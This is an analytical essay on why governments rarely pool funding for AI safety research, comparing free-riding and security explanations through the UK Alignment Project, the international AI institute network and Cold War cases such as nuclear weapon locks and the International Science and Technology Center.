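| Matching offers | Governments join once the offer is generous enough | Governments that expect to be harmed refuse any offer |
| Topics pooled | Secret topics are easier, because members can keep results from non-payers | Harmless topics come first, and weapons and cyber tests last |
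| Membership | Anyone who pays is welcome, including rivals | Only trusted allies may join, even if a rival offers money |

If China doubled its spending on open alignment research, a free-riding American government could cut its own programme and read the Chinese papers. A government worried about falling behind would be more likely to spend more. But Olson and Zeckhauser allow that in a severe emergency, countries may not cut back even when an ally does more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. If governments thought AI was that dangerous, it would be hard to identify free-riders by how they responded to another country's spending.

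The United States is the most useful test case because it leads in AI and has the largest economy among the likely members. Under alliance theory it should pay more than its share, whereas under the security explanation it should hold back. The American centre's small public budget supports the security explanation, but classified spending could reverse that. Even a large American contribution might come with conditions. Barrett describes how the permanent members of the UN Security Council decide on peacekeeping missions and pay most of the cost. When other countries pay more, they push to change the decision-making rules or the Council's membership. The United States might likewise pay generously for a fund if it could choose the topics and members.

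Suppose a foundation offers matching funds that cover part of the cost of any research a country buys. A country that gains 0.3 will accept once the foundation covers more than 70%. A country whose gain has fallen to 0.15 because of spillover will accept only if the foundation covers more than 85%. The leader, which the research leaves 0.1 worse off on balance, will refuse even if the foundation pays for everything. Like the free membership in the first section, this offer can't identify a government with milder worries, because that government would accept and look like any other free-rider.

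If free-riding were the only problem, governments should find it easier to pool money for classified cyber tests than for open research on flattery by AI models, because they could keep the test results from anyone who hadn't paid. If security worries were the problem, the open research should be easier to fund. The lack of money for open alignment research therefore fits free-riding better. But outsiders couldn't see a secret fund for cyber tests, so they can't check whether governments pool more money for those.

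Another paying member reduces the bill for everyone else. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that alliances usually want to grow for this reason, unlike companies, which are glad to see a competitor go bankrupt. If China offered to pay a fifth of the cost of a fund and the other members refused, saving money could not be their motive.

The burden-sharing explanation would be hard to defend if a government refused free membership, if a group of governments turned away a rival's money, or if governments still refused to join after others had made binding promises to pay. The demand-side explanation would be hard to defend if governments joined as soon as those promises were in place, or if they pooled money for sensitive work while leaving harmless topics unfunded.

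Many of the best-known facts fit both free-riding and security concerns. A national institute gives a government private benefits as well as control. Declarations without budgets fit both explanations because neither a free-rider nor a worried defence ministry loses anything by praising cooperation. Together they could even explain the Canadian and German grant, which went to a trusted partner and paid for activity in both countries.

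### Is the money too small to explain the refusal?

One objection to the burden-sharing explanation is that AI safety research is cheap by government standards. For a country with a defence budget of €50 billion, a €50 million contribution would equal 0.1% of that budget. It seems odd that such a country would risk a disaster to save so little.

The objection is stronger than it looks, because free-riding can explain the missing money only when the benefit of the research falls within a certain range. Suppose a fund costs €500 million a year and has ten equal members. If the research is worth less than €50 million a year to each of them, it isn't worth funding even together. If it is worth more than €500 million a year to any one of them, that country would gain even if it paid for everything itself.

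Now suppose German officials believe the programme would reduce the chance of an accident costing Germany €1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is €1 billion, twice the cost of the whole fund, so they should want to pay for it alone. The more seriously a government takes the warnings of catastrophe it signed at Bletchley, and the more it expects from the research, the harder it is to explain its refusal by free-riding.

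This doesn't quite rule out free-riding as the explanation. Even if Germany, Japan and Britain could each afford to pay alone, each might wait to see whether another would pay first. Anomaly makes this point about goods that only one country needs to supply. Leaders would rather leave the cost to someone else who can afford it. But waiting is risky when the benefit is worth twice the cost, and the countries should stop waiting sooner than they would if none could pay alone.

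There is also good evidence that governments leave small bills unpaid. Many countries fell behind on their United Nations contributions in the early 1960s, even though members could lose prestige and rights for not paying. Olson and Zeckhauser compared 97 members and found that countries with larger economies tended to pay more of what they owed, with a correlation of 0.40. The unpaid sums were tiny compared with national budgets, and it may have been no one's job to care about them.

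The same could happen inside a government that supports the idea of an AI safety fund. Its science minister would have to take €50 million from projects that already have supporters, and would get little credit for preventing an accident. Nobody would lose their job if the fund failed to start. However, Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that NATO's shared facilities cost little enough for small allies to gain some prestige by paying more than expected. A safety fund could be small enough to offer Norway or Singapore the same opportunity.

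The small sums are therefore evidence against the idea that governments refuse because of the cost, but weaker evidence against neglect. A government can neglect something it values, and to outsiders this looks much like free-riding.

### When governments doubt the risk

A government may also refuse because it isn't sure that the danger is real or that the research will work. Doubt can make it behave like a worried government or like a free-rider, depending on the question.

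In the five-country example, suppose each government thinks there is only an even chance that the research will be useful. Its expected gain falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the five together expect 0.75. A spillover loss of 0.15 would produce the same figures. Each government will refuse an equal share of the cost, even in a binding deal, and an observer could easily mistake this doubt for fear of helping a rival.

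A government that won't fund the research because it doubts the work is useful will still accept it for free, since a result that might be useless does no harm. This makes the government look like a free-rider. Asking it to explain itself may not help much, because "We need to see more evidence" is a reasonable answer from a doubter and also a convenient excuse for governments with other motives.

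Uncertainty about exactly where catastrophe begins can also make free-riding worse among governments that accept the danger. According to *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of research by Barrett, this uncertainty gives states an incentive to propose a weaker target than the one they know is best. They may then promise less than that target requires, and do less than they promised.

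Suppose ten governments knew that €500 million of research would prevent a disaster and that €499 million would not. If any of them withheld its €50 million share, the disaster would happen, so each would have a strong reason to pay. But if the necessary sum might be anything between €300 million and €900 million, withholding €50 million would only make the disaster somewhat more likely, and each government can tell itself that its share probably won't make the difference. Governments are in this second position with AI safety research, because nobody knows how much is enough.

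National spending can help somewhat to identify doubters. A government that doubts the danger should spend little on safety research at home or abroad, while one that fears leaks may spend heavily in secret. A government's reaction to new evidence could be more informative. If an AI system caused a serious accident, a doubter might raise its expected gain from 0.15 to 0.3. The five countries would then have good reason to fund the research together. But 0.3 is still less than 1, so the former doubter would have the ordinary free-rider's reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

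## What have governments paid for together so far?

The Alignment Project is the best test of these predictions, because the British, Canadian and Australian governments all back it. Britain launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026, new backers had brought the total to £27 million, and 60 projects had won grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

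### Who pays for the Alignment Project?

Companies and foundations also fund the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers, but doesn't give each one's share. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from Britain's science department (DSIT). That is about a fifth of the total.

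Canada promised C$1 million, about 3% of the original fund, which BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* puts at C$29 million. OpenAI later gave roughly ten times as much as Canada. These two contributions leave about £21 million for all the other backers, and Britain's share could be anything up to that amount.

The Canadian money also came on the condition that it be used "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research" (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which manages the money, chose four projects at universities in Toronto and Alberta. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

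One of the four projects studies failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every ten million conversations, a tester who runs 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. The project will adapt statistical methods for rare events to estimate such risks. Every country could use the results, but all the project's funding stays in Canada.

Other backers did fund work in other countries. LawZero, the Montreal organisation that later won the large grant from Canada and Germany, received an Alignment Project grant for Scientist AI. Scientist AI isn't one of CIFAR's four projects, so another backer presumably paid for it. Researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford also won grants, although the American government is not a backer. Some of that money may have come from American companies.

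Canada later promised LawZero 150 times as much as it had promised the Alignment Project, which suggests that a lack of money was not why its contribution to the project was small. The two are not direct substitutes, because LawZero needs expensive computing power to build a system, but the difference fits the joint-product model.

### A pooled fund or a British fund with partners?

Like a pooled fund, the Alignment Project has common rules for applying. Researchers of any nationality can apply through the British science department's website, and all applications are judged on the same five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

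After that, each backer may score proposals by its own criteria and write its own grant terms, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The system is a little like a shared university application, where a student fills in one form but each university makes its own decision. The Alignment Project is therefore better described as a British fund with partners.

It is still much closer to a pooled fund than the LawZero grant is, because the team in Nairobi could apply. Its university would have to be eligible for money from Kenya's main research funder and pass financial checks. If the team won, it would normally receive its money monthly in arrears, so the university would have to pay the first salaries itself. The team could not receive any of the Canadian contribution.

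The team would face a lot of competition, since the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, from eight countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals, so about 41 teams wrote a full application but received no grant. At the average grant of roughly £450,000, funding the rest of the shortlist would have cost about £18 million more, though the reviewers may have thought some of those projects too weak to fund.

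Other governments had a chance to provide that money. At the launch, Britain invited governments, philanthropists and companies to join, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February, only one more government, Australia, had joined.

Security worries are a poor explanation for why so few governments joined. A government with such worries could have joined on Canada's terms and given up very little control, by paying only its own researchers, choosing harmless topics and writing its own grant agreement. But this arrangement did not prevent free-riding, because France or Japan could read the published research without helping to pay for it. The small number of governments therefore fits the burden-sharing explanation better. Neglect would have produced the same result, and a government with its own research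 programme may have seen no need for another.

The Alignment Project does not guarantee that its results will be public. Any limits on publication vary by project and funder, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Companies can receive venture capital instead of a grant, and their investors may want to keep commercial information private. Researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on.

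These flexible rules let the fund take on some sensitive work. It accepts research on new threats as well as defences, and teams can ask for dedicated computers for security reasons. A government worried about leaks could therefore decide project by project what to withhold. But a backer cannot be sure in advance that it will see everything the others have paid for.

### Why does a security institute run it?

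Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, linked alignment research to "safeguarding our national security". He also said it would make AI better at delivering growth and public services. The British government expected solving alignment to increase trust in AI and keep the country's competitive edge. In this case, national-security framing helped justify paying foreign researchers, including some in countries that contributed nothing.

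The institute's own researchers also spend several weeks helping shortlisted teams improve their proposals, and they typically hold monthly calls with the winners. They can therefore learn what works and what fails long before a paper appears, an advantage that other countries don't get. That is a good reason for the institute to run the fund itself instead of contributing to someone else's.

Britain also funds research abroad on its own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers researchers at universities and non-profits around the world between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on AI safety and security. Britain therefore behaves a bit like Big Atlantis in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a role one would expect the United States to play.

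Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that the Alignment Project launched a week after the White House called for similar funding. That call was part of the AI Action Plan, which put DARPA in charge. The episode fits a preference for national control better than it fits free-riding or a belief that the research was worthless. A pure free-rider would have let Britain pay, and a government that saw no value in the research would not have proposed it. But a proposal commits no money, and the plan did not say how much the government would spend.

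The Alignment Project's future depends heavily on Britain. In February 2026 the British government promised that a second round would open in the summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and said it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. If money or staff were short, the partners could in theory have kept the programme going, but they had no joint organisation to run it.

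### What does the international network share?

The network of institutes has more members than the Alignment Project but requires less of them. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

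The network's members each seem to fund their own work. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes meetings, guidance and articles by individual members, but no common budget. The closest thing to one was the more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content that was announced at the network's first meeting, in November 2024, but that total combined separate commitments from governments and foundations.

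Members have also tested AI models together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States as a participant. The exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, and found that models' safeguards worked better in some than in others.

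Cooperation made sense here because each institute could bring something the others lacked. A Kenyan tester will notice a dangerous answer in Swahili that a British tester may miss. If Kenya left the exercise, another country could not easily replace its speakers by spending more. Each institute is also less tempted to free-ride, because it has to do its part to get useful results about its own language.

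A later exercise tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools to carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Governments tested cybersecurity together within a year of the network's first meeting, although under the security explanation they should have left it until last. The testers were mainly trying to learn how to run such tests, and they could cooperate on a sensitive subject because their tasks came from public benchmarks and weren't secret.

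The network published its first guidance document in July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks a model's answers. A tester might ask 1,000 science questions, have a second model mark the answers and have people check a sample of the marks. The guidance advises testers to decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing the questions. Otherwise, a model might get a high score because the questions had appeared in its training data.

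The document leaves out several kinds of test that worry security officials more: attempts to break a model's safeguards, evaluations of AI agents, and experiments on whether a model makes people better at difficult tasks, which could include building a weapon. This seems to fit the security explanation, which predicts that governments will begin with harmless topics. But the network also had a practical reason for leaving them out. It wrote the guidance for outside testers and expects automated tests to be among the first that new testers run. It has promised to look at agents next.

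One part of the guidance explains how to draw out a model's full abilities, for example by adjusting the instructions over several attempts. Bucknall and colleagues identified such techniques as one way joint evaluations could help a rival, but ten members, including the United States, still published advice on them for anyone to read. The advice is fairly general and builds on a public American draft, so China probably gained little from it. Its publication suggests that these governments can tell a small spillover from a serious one.

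Members still withhold some information. Canada's institute, part of ISED, the department that published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, wants testers to be open about their purpose and methods. But it would withhold test data about weapons and cyberattacks, and details of successful ways to get past safeguards, to prevent misuse and keep the answers out of models' training data. These are reasons not to publish the data, but they would not prevent ten governments from sharing it among themselves.

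The United States has remained in the network under President Trump. It hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and NIST (2026) said that its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. NIST also noted that the early consensus reflected much of the centre's own work. Membership takes some staff time and gives the United States influence over how other countries test American models. A government could accept those terms even if it wanted to free-ride on others' funding or its defence ministry was worried about security, so American membership is little evidence of whether the country would pay into a fund.

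Not all members have money to spare. The network includes Kenya, and the French institute has written about what testers should prioritise when time, computing power and expertise are limited. A common budget could ease those limits, but the network has avoided arguing about who pays by doing only work that each member can afford alone.

### Why do so many countries support the International AI Safety Report?

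The International AI Safety Report reviews what researchers know about advanced AI and its risks. More than 100 experts produced the second edition before the AI summit in India in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. They found a lot of uncertainty about how AI will develop and what dangers it will bring.

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit. Its AI Security Institute hosts the staff who coordinate the work, so Britain presumably pays for most of it. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition. Their governments did not have to build a laboratory or pay into a shared fund.

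The report also avoids most of the security objections. Its writers summarise published research, so they don't need secret test questions or access to unreleased models, and they leave policy recommendations to governments. A country can nominate an expert without promising to regulate its companies, and the expert may be able to correct mistakes about that country's research.

One willing country is enough to produce a report like this, which makes it close to a best-shot good. Britain pays, everyone can read the result, and countries don't have to agree on how to divide the bill. This fits the burden-sharing theory, but the report also contains no secrets, so it fits the security explanation equally well. Its popularity therefore doesn't help much in choosing between them. Summarising existing research is also much cheaper than doing new research, and a laboratory would have to pay its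 staff continuously.

### Why does the United States spend so little?

The American centre gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Since the American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, Britain spends around 60 times as much on its institute relative to the size of its economy. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, worth about $7.5 million, would cover three-quarters of the American centre's annual budget.

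Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, or about US$7 million a year. The American centre gets only slightly more, although Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's.

The small American budget is evidence against both the theory of alliances and the idea that the United States simply prefers generous national programmes it can control. A government with that preference should give its own centre plenty of money and refuse to pay into anyone else's fund. The United States seems to have done neither, at least in public.

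One possible reason is that President Trump appears to doubt the danger. Another is that American companies already do a lot of testing, so the government may see its centre as a small body that checks their work. Either reason could apply even if the government had no fear of helping China.

The money may also be in the classified budgets of the NSA and the Energy Department. If those agencies spend heavily on AI tests, the United States prefers well-funded national work, and the security explanation becomes much stronger.

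Large secret budgets could even mean that the theory of alliances holds after all. Suppose the NSA discovers that a new model can shut down power stations, and the developer fixes the problem before release. People in Germany and Kenya are then safer too, although their governments never saw the test and paid nothing for it. The size of the NSA's budget alone would not show whether the agency was providing a public good or guarding a national advantage. An outsider would also need to know whether the agency shared its results or the improvements that followed.

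Even without secret spending, comparing institutes' budgets can mislead. Two other British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also contribute to the Alignment Project, so counting only the institute's budget would miss some of Britain's spending on alignment. The same problem arises in the United States, where DARPA and the National Science Foundation also fund research on AI.

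Elsewhere, the institutes are even harder to separate from the organisations around them. Japan's belongs to a government agency for information technology, South Korea's to a large electronics research institute and Singapore's to a centre at Nanyang Technological University. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and must enforce the AI Act as well as evaluate models. Hiring 20 lawyers to investigate companies would raise its budget without paying for any more safety research. A fair comparison would count research grants and technical staff in every country and leave out the cost of regulation.

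### What reasons have officials given?

Several of the officials who announced these programmes stressed the benefits to their own countries. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said paying Canadian researchers through the Alignment Project would build "long-term economic resilience" and strengthen the country's position as a leader in responsible AI. Kyle talked about British security, growth and jobs.

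Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, called alignment "urgent and under-resourced" and said that international coordination was necessary. His institute had already decided to spend public money on the problem, so he was probably also trying to persuade other governments to contribute.

None of these officials gave a reason for refusing to join a larger fund. Solomon's government did not explain why it limited its contribution to Canadian researchers, and the American statement about advancing national interests concerned evaluation standards. Neither is an admission that a government feared leaks or wanted others to pay. Canada may have just wanted to support its own universities, not to protect secrets or leave Britain to fund the work.

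Press releases are also a poor place to look for such reasons, because governments publish them to celebrate what they have agreed to do. A minister who turned down an invitation to the Alignment Project would have had no reason to announce it. Parliamentary evidence, budget hearings and negotiators' accounts are more promising, since officials there may have to explain why they rejected a proposal or cut its funding.

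## Have rival states shared safety work on other sensitive technologies?

The United States shared nuclear safety work with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, helped pay former Soviet weapons scientists for civilian research, and ran a satellite network with much of the world. The satellite network wasn't a safety project, but it is an example of how governments can split the cost of a technology that also has military uses. It is easier to find out why governments refused to cooperate on these older technologies than with AI, because some of the scientists and officials involved have since retired and described what their superiors turned down.

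### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Without the code the weapon won't arm, so neither a thief nor a rogue officer can set it off. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Around the same time, the United States shared the locks' basic designs with the Soviet Union.

The Americans had a selfish reason to explain their weapon locks to the Soviets, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Each country paid for its own locks, so they had no shared budget to argue over or joint programme to close down.

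When China asked for help with the locks, however, the US Energy Department refused. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had brought the request home from a visit to China's nuclear test site in 1982. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that the department believed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The treaty's main purpose is to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and China had tested its first one in 1964, so the legal argument may have been an excuse for a decision officials already preferred.

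The refusal may not have kept the technology from China. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, told the Energy Department in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with the locks. Nobody outside the Russian and Chinese governments seems to have confirmed his suspicion.

American officials worried that Pakistan might respond to having safer weapons by keeping them closer to launch. Suppose a country stores its warheads and missiles separately, so that a launch takes several hours to prepare. Separate storage protects it against a rogue officer. With good locks, it might feel safe keeping complete missiles ready to fire within minutes. The risk of an unauthorised launch would still be low, but in a crisis its leaders would have less time to discover that a warning of attack was false. RAND reports that American policymakers feared this would increase the overall danger.

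Although the United States withheld the locks that go inside nuclear weapons, it did help Pakistan guard its arsenal. According to press reports in 2007, it had spent almost $100 million on this since 2001, including equipment and training for the guards.

RAND also thinks personal contact helped. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before the United States shared the locks. With China and Pakistan, a lack of such contact hindered sharing, even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. This evidence is hard to weigh, because governments that are willing to share technology are probably also more willing to let their experts meet.

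### What happened when American and Chinese weapons scientists met?

China's weapons scientists wanted that contact. In February 1994 a delegation toured Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site, since Americans had visited China's test site in 1990, but the Energy Department refused. That October, Hecker took four colleagues to China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang. Their hosts talked openly about their work but did not mention that they were testing a nuclear device elsewhere in China that same week.

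*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates the official exchange to July 1994, when the State Department asked the Energy Department to set it up. Hecker says it resulted from more than a decade of contact between scientists. The two governments limited it mostly to guarding and tracking nuclear material, checking compliance with arms agreements and controlling exports.

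The biggest event took place in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, where the two sides fitted out a model storage site for nuclear material. The Americans brought security cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and a bar-code system. The Chinese provided the building, the fencing and instruments that identify nuclear material without damaging it. Each side paid for part of the work, and the funding for running and supervising the exchange would have been enough to employ only about two people full-time.

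American officials controlled the exchange closely. A group from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the White House and the arms control agency oversaw it and approved the topics in advance. The organisers checked the Chinese participants' backgrounds, decided which parts of the laboratories they could enter and briefed the American scientists on how to handle sensitive questions. Hecker had hoped to include basic science and weapons safety, and found the bureaucracy "stifling". He thinks the Americans lost the close ties they had built with China's weapons scientists because of these controls, well before any scandal.

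The scandal began in 1995, when an informant approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China knew details of seven American nuclear warheads, including an advanced one for submarines. In 1998 a committee of the House of Representatives that was investigating American satellite companies, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its report accused China of stealing warhead designs. After newspapers published the accusation in early 1999, Los Alamos fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

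A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and had probably used them to speed up its own designs. But the panel urged the government not to end scientific contacts, because they could make nuclear weapons safer. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, which defends the exchange against the committee, says that the exchange had elaborate controls from the beginning.

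The dates also make the exchange an unlikely source of the leak, since the informant appeared in 1995 and the workshops started in 1996. Earlier visits could have caused it, but Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations about Los Alamos. He directed the laboratory for most of those years, so he has an interest in defending it.

His own account also gives security officials reason to worry. He believes the Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories recruited scientists and organised research. China later rebuilt its weapons programme around modern science, apparently on the American model. Even visitors who are kept away from warhead designs can notice that a laboratory's best young physicists came from universities.

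China ended the exchange by cutting off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories, while Congress and American officials strongly discouraged contact from their side. In late 2003, both sides showed interest in starting again. But General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both countries. American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", so the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

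Work with China's civilian institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. Even this official cooperation has since broken down because of strategic competition, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit that still brings together experts from both countries. Hecker's review of Russian publications suggests that China's weapons scientists have worked with Russia since the early 1990s on science more closely related to weapons than anything in the American programme.

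### The Russian exchange lasted longer

The United States was more generous with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear laboratories could barely pay their staff, and American officials feared somebody would steal or sell nuclear material. Congress allowed the government to spend up to $400 million from the defence budget in the first year on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Laboratories from the two countries also worked together on warhead safety under an agreement that ran from 1994 to 2005.

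The scientists looked for ways to check a weapon without revealing its design. In 2000 the Americans demonstrated one such method to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. Instruments measured the radiation from a sealed container, and a computer compared the results with agreed limits. The inspectors saw only a green or red light for each question, such as whether the container held more than a certain amount of plutonium, because the measurements themselves could have revealed how the weapon worked. Both sides had to trust the computer, which gave them a good reason to design such systems together.

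The two countries also argued for years about access to equipment that the United States had paid for. The Americans wanted to see how the Russians used it, but some of it was in buildings that Russia did not want foreigners to enter. Other nuclear security work continued after the warhead agreement ended, until Russia stopped most of it at the end of 2014, the year it annexed Crimea.

The two exchanges may have differed partly because one partner had more to learn than the other. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with about 45 for China. Hecker says the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, while China clearly had more to learn. But Russia was also weaker in the 1990s than it had been for decades, and the danger of theft was more urgent there.

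### A fund for weapons scientists

The same fear of theft led to the International Science and Technology Center, the closest historical example of a pooled fund for sensitive research. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in November 1992, and it opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so they wouldn't need to sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

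At first, the United States and the Europeans each promised about $25 million, and Japan promised $17 million. Canada, Norway and South Korea joined later. By the time Russia left, the centre had supported more than 2,700 projects worth over $800 million, or about $300,000 each on average, and had paid more than 70,000 people. A sister centre in Kyiv did similar work.

If a Siberian laboratory that had once developed biological weapons wanted to study vaccines, its proposal first needed the consent of the Russian government, which could reject any project that might reveal secrets. The funding governments then reviewed the proposal's scientific value and the risk that it could help someone build weapons. Each government chose which approved projects to fund. The centre paid the scientists directly, free of Russian tax, and could inspect the work and the accounts.

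These rules let every government protect itself, but they also made the fund less of a shared pool. An American official could refuse to pay for the vaccine project while a Japanese official supported it. The money was also reserved for scientists from the former Soviet Union, so the hypothetical team in Nairobi could not have applied.

The centre's main weakness was that it could supervise a project but not everything else a scientist did. In 2001 America's congressional auditors reported that the State Department did not monitor the scientists' work outside their projects, so someone could work on vaccines and Russian weapons in the same week. There were also questions about who received the money. When the auditors examined a related Energy Department programme in 2007, they found that more than half of the scientists in their sample had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass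 destruction.

Some evidence suggests that Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work in countries such as North Korea or Iran. In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in such a country, but those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey measured what people said they might do, and the scientists who won grants may already have differed from the others.

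Russia's parliament never ratified the agreement, so the centre operated in Moscow for two decades under a provisional arrangement. In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev decided that Russia would withdraw. The country was much richer by then, and officials said the centre had done its job. Some Russian security officials reportedly also suspected it of helping foreigners learn about Russian research. The withdrawal took effect in 2015, and the centre moved its work to Kazakhstan.

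### How the United States protected its lead in satellites

INTELSAT, an organisation founded in 1964 to run the first worldwide network of communication satellites, had a commercial and political purpose. The United States wanted to keep its technical lead and win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. Members shared the network's costs and profits, and got international telephone calls and television broadcasts that most could not have afforded to provide alone.

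At first the American member, Comsat, a private company created by Congress, held about 60% of the votes and managed the network. Important decisions also needed some support from other members. European governments complained that Comsat used its position to win business for American manufacturers. In the permanent agreement of 1971, the members capped any one country's voting share at 40% and arranged for Comsat to stop managing the network.

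Armies could use satellites to talk to distant troops, and a rocket that can launch a satellite can often be adapted to carry a warhead. The United States therefore shared ground stations widely but restricted exports of rocket technology. American and British engineers ran detailed courses for station operators, and by 1979 even the Soviet Union and Cuba had INTELSAT stations. But until 1983, every INTELSAT satellite took off from an American launch site.

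Officials did not always agree on which parts were safe to share. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling China a ground station because it would improve communications within the Chinese armed forces.

American control over launches lasted for nearly two decades, but it also helped to create a competitor. When France and West Germany built their own communication satellite, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete with INTELSAT. That condition gave France and its partners a strong reason to develop a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and launched an INTELSAT satellite from French Guiana four years later.

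Security disputes did not end INTELSAT. As private satellite companies grew and competition increased, its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

### Did security concerns stop cooperation or pay for it?

Security concerns had different effects in these cases, and sometimes more than one in the same case:

| Case | Effect of security concerns | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Locks, Soviet Union | Gave the United States a reason to share | Each country for its own locks |
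| Locks, China and Pakistan | Contributed to the refusals, at least with Pakistan | Nobody shared the cost |
| US–China laboratories | Limited the topics, then ended the exchange | Each side for its own part |
| US–Russia laboratories | Gave the United States a reason to pay, but limited access | Mostly the United States |
| Science centre | Gave several governments a reason to pay | The United States, Europe, Japan and later others |
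| INTELSAT | Kept rocket technology out | All members |

The science centre is evidence against the argument that national-security framing makes governments unwilling to pay into a shared fund. Few subjects are more closely tied to national security than weapons scientists, and governments funded the centre because of that tie. They even paid people in a country that had been their main enemy a few years earlier.

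But Russia in 1992 was a weakened rival, and its government wanted the money. American officials had more to fear from a scientist moving to Iran than from one doing better vaccine research in Siberia. In terms of the demand-side explanation, the security benefit was large and the rival's relative gain was small. An American official today might reach the opposite judgment about AI research with China.

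One country's large lead can make cooperation easier or harder. It made cooperation easier in INTELSAT, where the American lead gave the United States a lot of power over the rules. The United States was also far ahead of China in nuclear weapons, but this made American officials more nervous, because China could learn more from each visit. The United States could keep the most dangerous part of the satellite work, the rockets, on its own territory, but it couldn't stop visiting scientists from taking home what they learned.

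The science centre is also evidence against relying too heavily on free-riding as an explanation. If a bioweapons expert stayed in Siberia, people in Brazil and India were safer too, although their governments paid nothing. The United States, Europe and Japan still contributed, and none of the three paid more than about 40% of the first $67 million. This resembles the group of four in the five-country example. INTELSAT is a weaker test, because it could refuse to carry the calls of a country that didn't pay.

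### Sharing an idea is different from sharing a budget

The locks are the best example of rivals sharing a safety idea, but they are weak evidence about whether rivals would share a budget. One government can decide on its own to explain an idea, at almost no cost. A common fund needs several governments to agree on contributions, projects and auditors, and then to keep paying every year. Unlike sharing an idea, though, joining a fund is reversible, because a government can stop paying if relations get worse.

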